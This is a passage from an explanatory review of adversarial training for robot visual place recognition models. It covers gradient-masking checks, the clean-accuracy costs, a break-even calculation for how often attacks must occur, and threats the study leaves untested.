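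Removing the anchor roughly doubled Recall@1 at 4/255 on MSLS and more than tripled it on Nordland. At this strength, the anchor appears to preserve clean accuracy but reduce robustness, although Kira and colleagues present it as serving both. The anchor is useful because it keeps the clean loss within the limit, which no checkpoint did without it.

Shorter runs showed that training has to update the whole network. With four or eight blocks of DINOv2 frozen, the robust score within the limit was at most 0.15%, compared with 35.4% with none frozen. Training on two additional kinds of attack, designed around how people perceive images, reduced that 35.4% score to 6.3%, so broader protection may be hard to add.

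### Checking for gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a weak defence look strong because the gradients do not lead the attacker to harmful changes that exist. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs. Single-step attacks may beat iterative ones, attacks without access to the model may beat those with it, and random search may find harmful changes that gradient-based attacks miss. Allowing larger changes may not help the attacker, and some answers may stay correct even when the size of the change is unlimited.

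Kira and colleagues made four checks on SuperVLAD. At an attack budget of 4/255, the results of 20-step and 100-step attacks differed by at most 0.4 points on every test set. On MSLS, using 500 steps or three restarts did not change the result. Recall@1 never rose as the budget increased, and it fell to zero at about 32/255.

Checks for gradient masking can expose a bad defence, but passing them does not prove that a defence is free of masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that two existing tests would have given strong evidence of masking in a defence its designers believed to be robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) present a defence that masks gradients without showing the usual signs.

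The checks on ARAFT are also limited because all the attacks maximise the same rank score, which considers only the five wrong images that were closest before the attack. More steps and restarts test how well an attack maximises that score, but not whether another objective would do more damage. An attack that updated its list of wrong images at every step would be a useful further test. Still, adversarial training has a good record of avoiding gradient masking, so the robustness is probably real, if perhaps somewhat overstated. The evidence for it is empirical, whereas *RetrievalGuard* (2022) aims at provable robustness for image retrieval.

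### What robustness costs

Kira and colleagues enforced the five-point limit on clean loss only for the validation cities. On Pitts30k, SuperVLAD lost 1.6 points and BoQ lost 2.5, but both lost 9.4 points on the MSLS test cities. Their losses were 17.0 and 18.8 points, respectively, on Nordland, and 21.1 and 23.6 on SPED, whose fixed cameras record changes of season and light unlike any in the training images.

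Further training lowers performance even without attacks. Kira and colleagues trained a copy of SuperVLAD on the same data with no attacks, and it lost 6.5 points on Nordland but only 1.8 on SPED. Most of the robust model's loss therefore comes from learning to resist attacks. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes one common explanation, that networks rely partly on features that are useful for recognition but easily disturbed by tiny changes. A model that learns to ignore these features loses useful information. Matching a snowy scene to a green one may depend heavily on such features, though nobody has tested this for VPR.

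Robust training also lowers the accuracy of image classifiers on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, the 30 robust models scored on average 8.5 points below ordinary models of the same design and kept 46.7% accuracy under attack at 4/255. ARAFT loses 12.3 or 13.6 points on average and keeps 22.8% or 26.0% under attack. The tasks differ, but robust VPR looks less mature than robust image classification.

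Since the anchor needs no place labels, Kira and colleagues suggest applying it to unlabelled images from the robot's own environment. They have not tried this, and they advise measuring the clean loss in that environment before relying on a trained model. A robot could also run the released and trained models together. In Bunzel's comparison, a hybrid of a robust and an ordinary classifier had the smallest clean loss of the robust models on one standard test of small photographs. For VPR, running both would double the computation and require a second database, whereas replacing the model only requires the robot to recompute its stored descriptors.

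### How rare attacks must be

A robot that is seldom attacked may get more correct matches from the released model. Let p be the share of images that the attacker alters, c the clean Recall@1 that training costs, and A the trained model's Recall@1 under attack. The released model gets nothing right under attack, so it is better overall when

(1 − p)c > pA, which means p < c / (c + A).

For SuperVLAD on MSLS, with perturbations of up to 2/255, adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 9.4 percentage points and raises it on altered images by 38.0. The released and trained models therefore perform equally well when the attacker alters about 20% of the images. If the attacker alters 100 of 1,000 images, the released model matches about 620 correctly and the trained model about 573. If the attacker alters 300, the released model matches about 482 correctly and the trained model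 about 530.

The break-even point varies widely between environments. At 2/255, it is 2% on Pitts30k, 32% on SPED and 41% on Nordland. At 4/255, it rises to 82% on Nordland, so the defence is worth having there only under nearly constant attack.

This average gives every image equal weight, but an attacker who can choose when to strike will target the images that matter most. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked programs that play Atari video games. They struck only when the choice of move mattered, such as when the ball was about to reach the paddle in Pong, and did as much damage as a constant attack while altering a quarter as many images. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* reports a similar result for mapping. Altering 39% of the frames, at moments when processing was slow, caused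 an average trajectory error of 0.61 metres, compared with 0.63 metres when every frame was altered.

Suppose a robot takes 1,400 images along a route and an attacker alters only the 20 before a junction, by up to 2/255. At the MSLS rates, the released model would match about 950 of the 1,400 correctly and the trained model about 830. But the released model would match none of the 20 altered images, while the trained model would match perhaps eight, which could decide whether the robot turns. Because successive images look alike, the trained model might also fail on all 20, and an attacker who knows the route could choose a junction where that happens.

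### What remains untested

Kira and colleagues tested only digital changes to the query image, not patches, objects in the scene or altered databases. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe tiny pixel changes as a limited model of real threats. They argue that a system that cannot withstand such changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, but that withstanding them does not guarantee safety. A poster replaces the pixels it covers, so a model trained on changes of 4/255 may have gained little protection against it.

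Training the network cannot stop an attacker who overwrites numbers in the finished descriptor. If training weakens the model's correct matches, it could make this attack slightly easier, because the attacker would have to copy fewer numbers.

The evaluation also omits transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks. For a robot, the most important omission is the along-track error. Kira and colleagues report Recall@1, with a tolerance of 25 metres on the street images, so the extra errors the trained model makes on clean MSLS images could be 30 metres or several kilometres. Nobody has yet driven a robot with a model trained this way, with or without an attacker.
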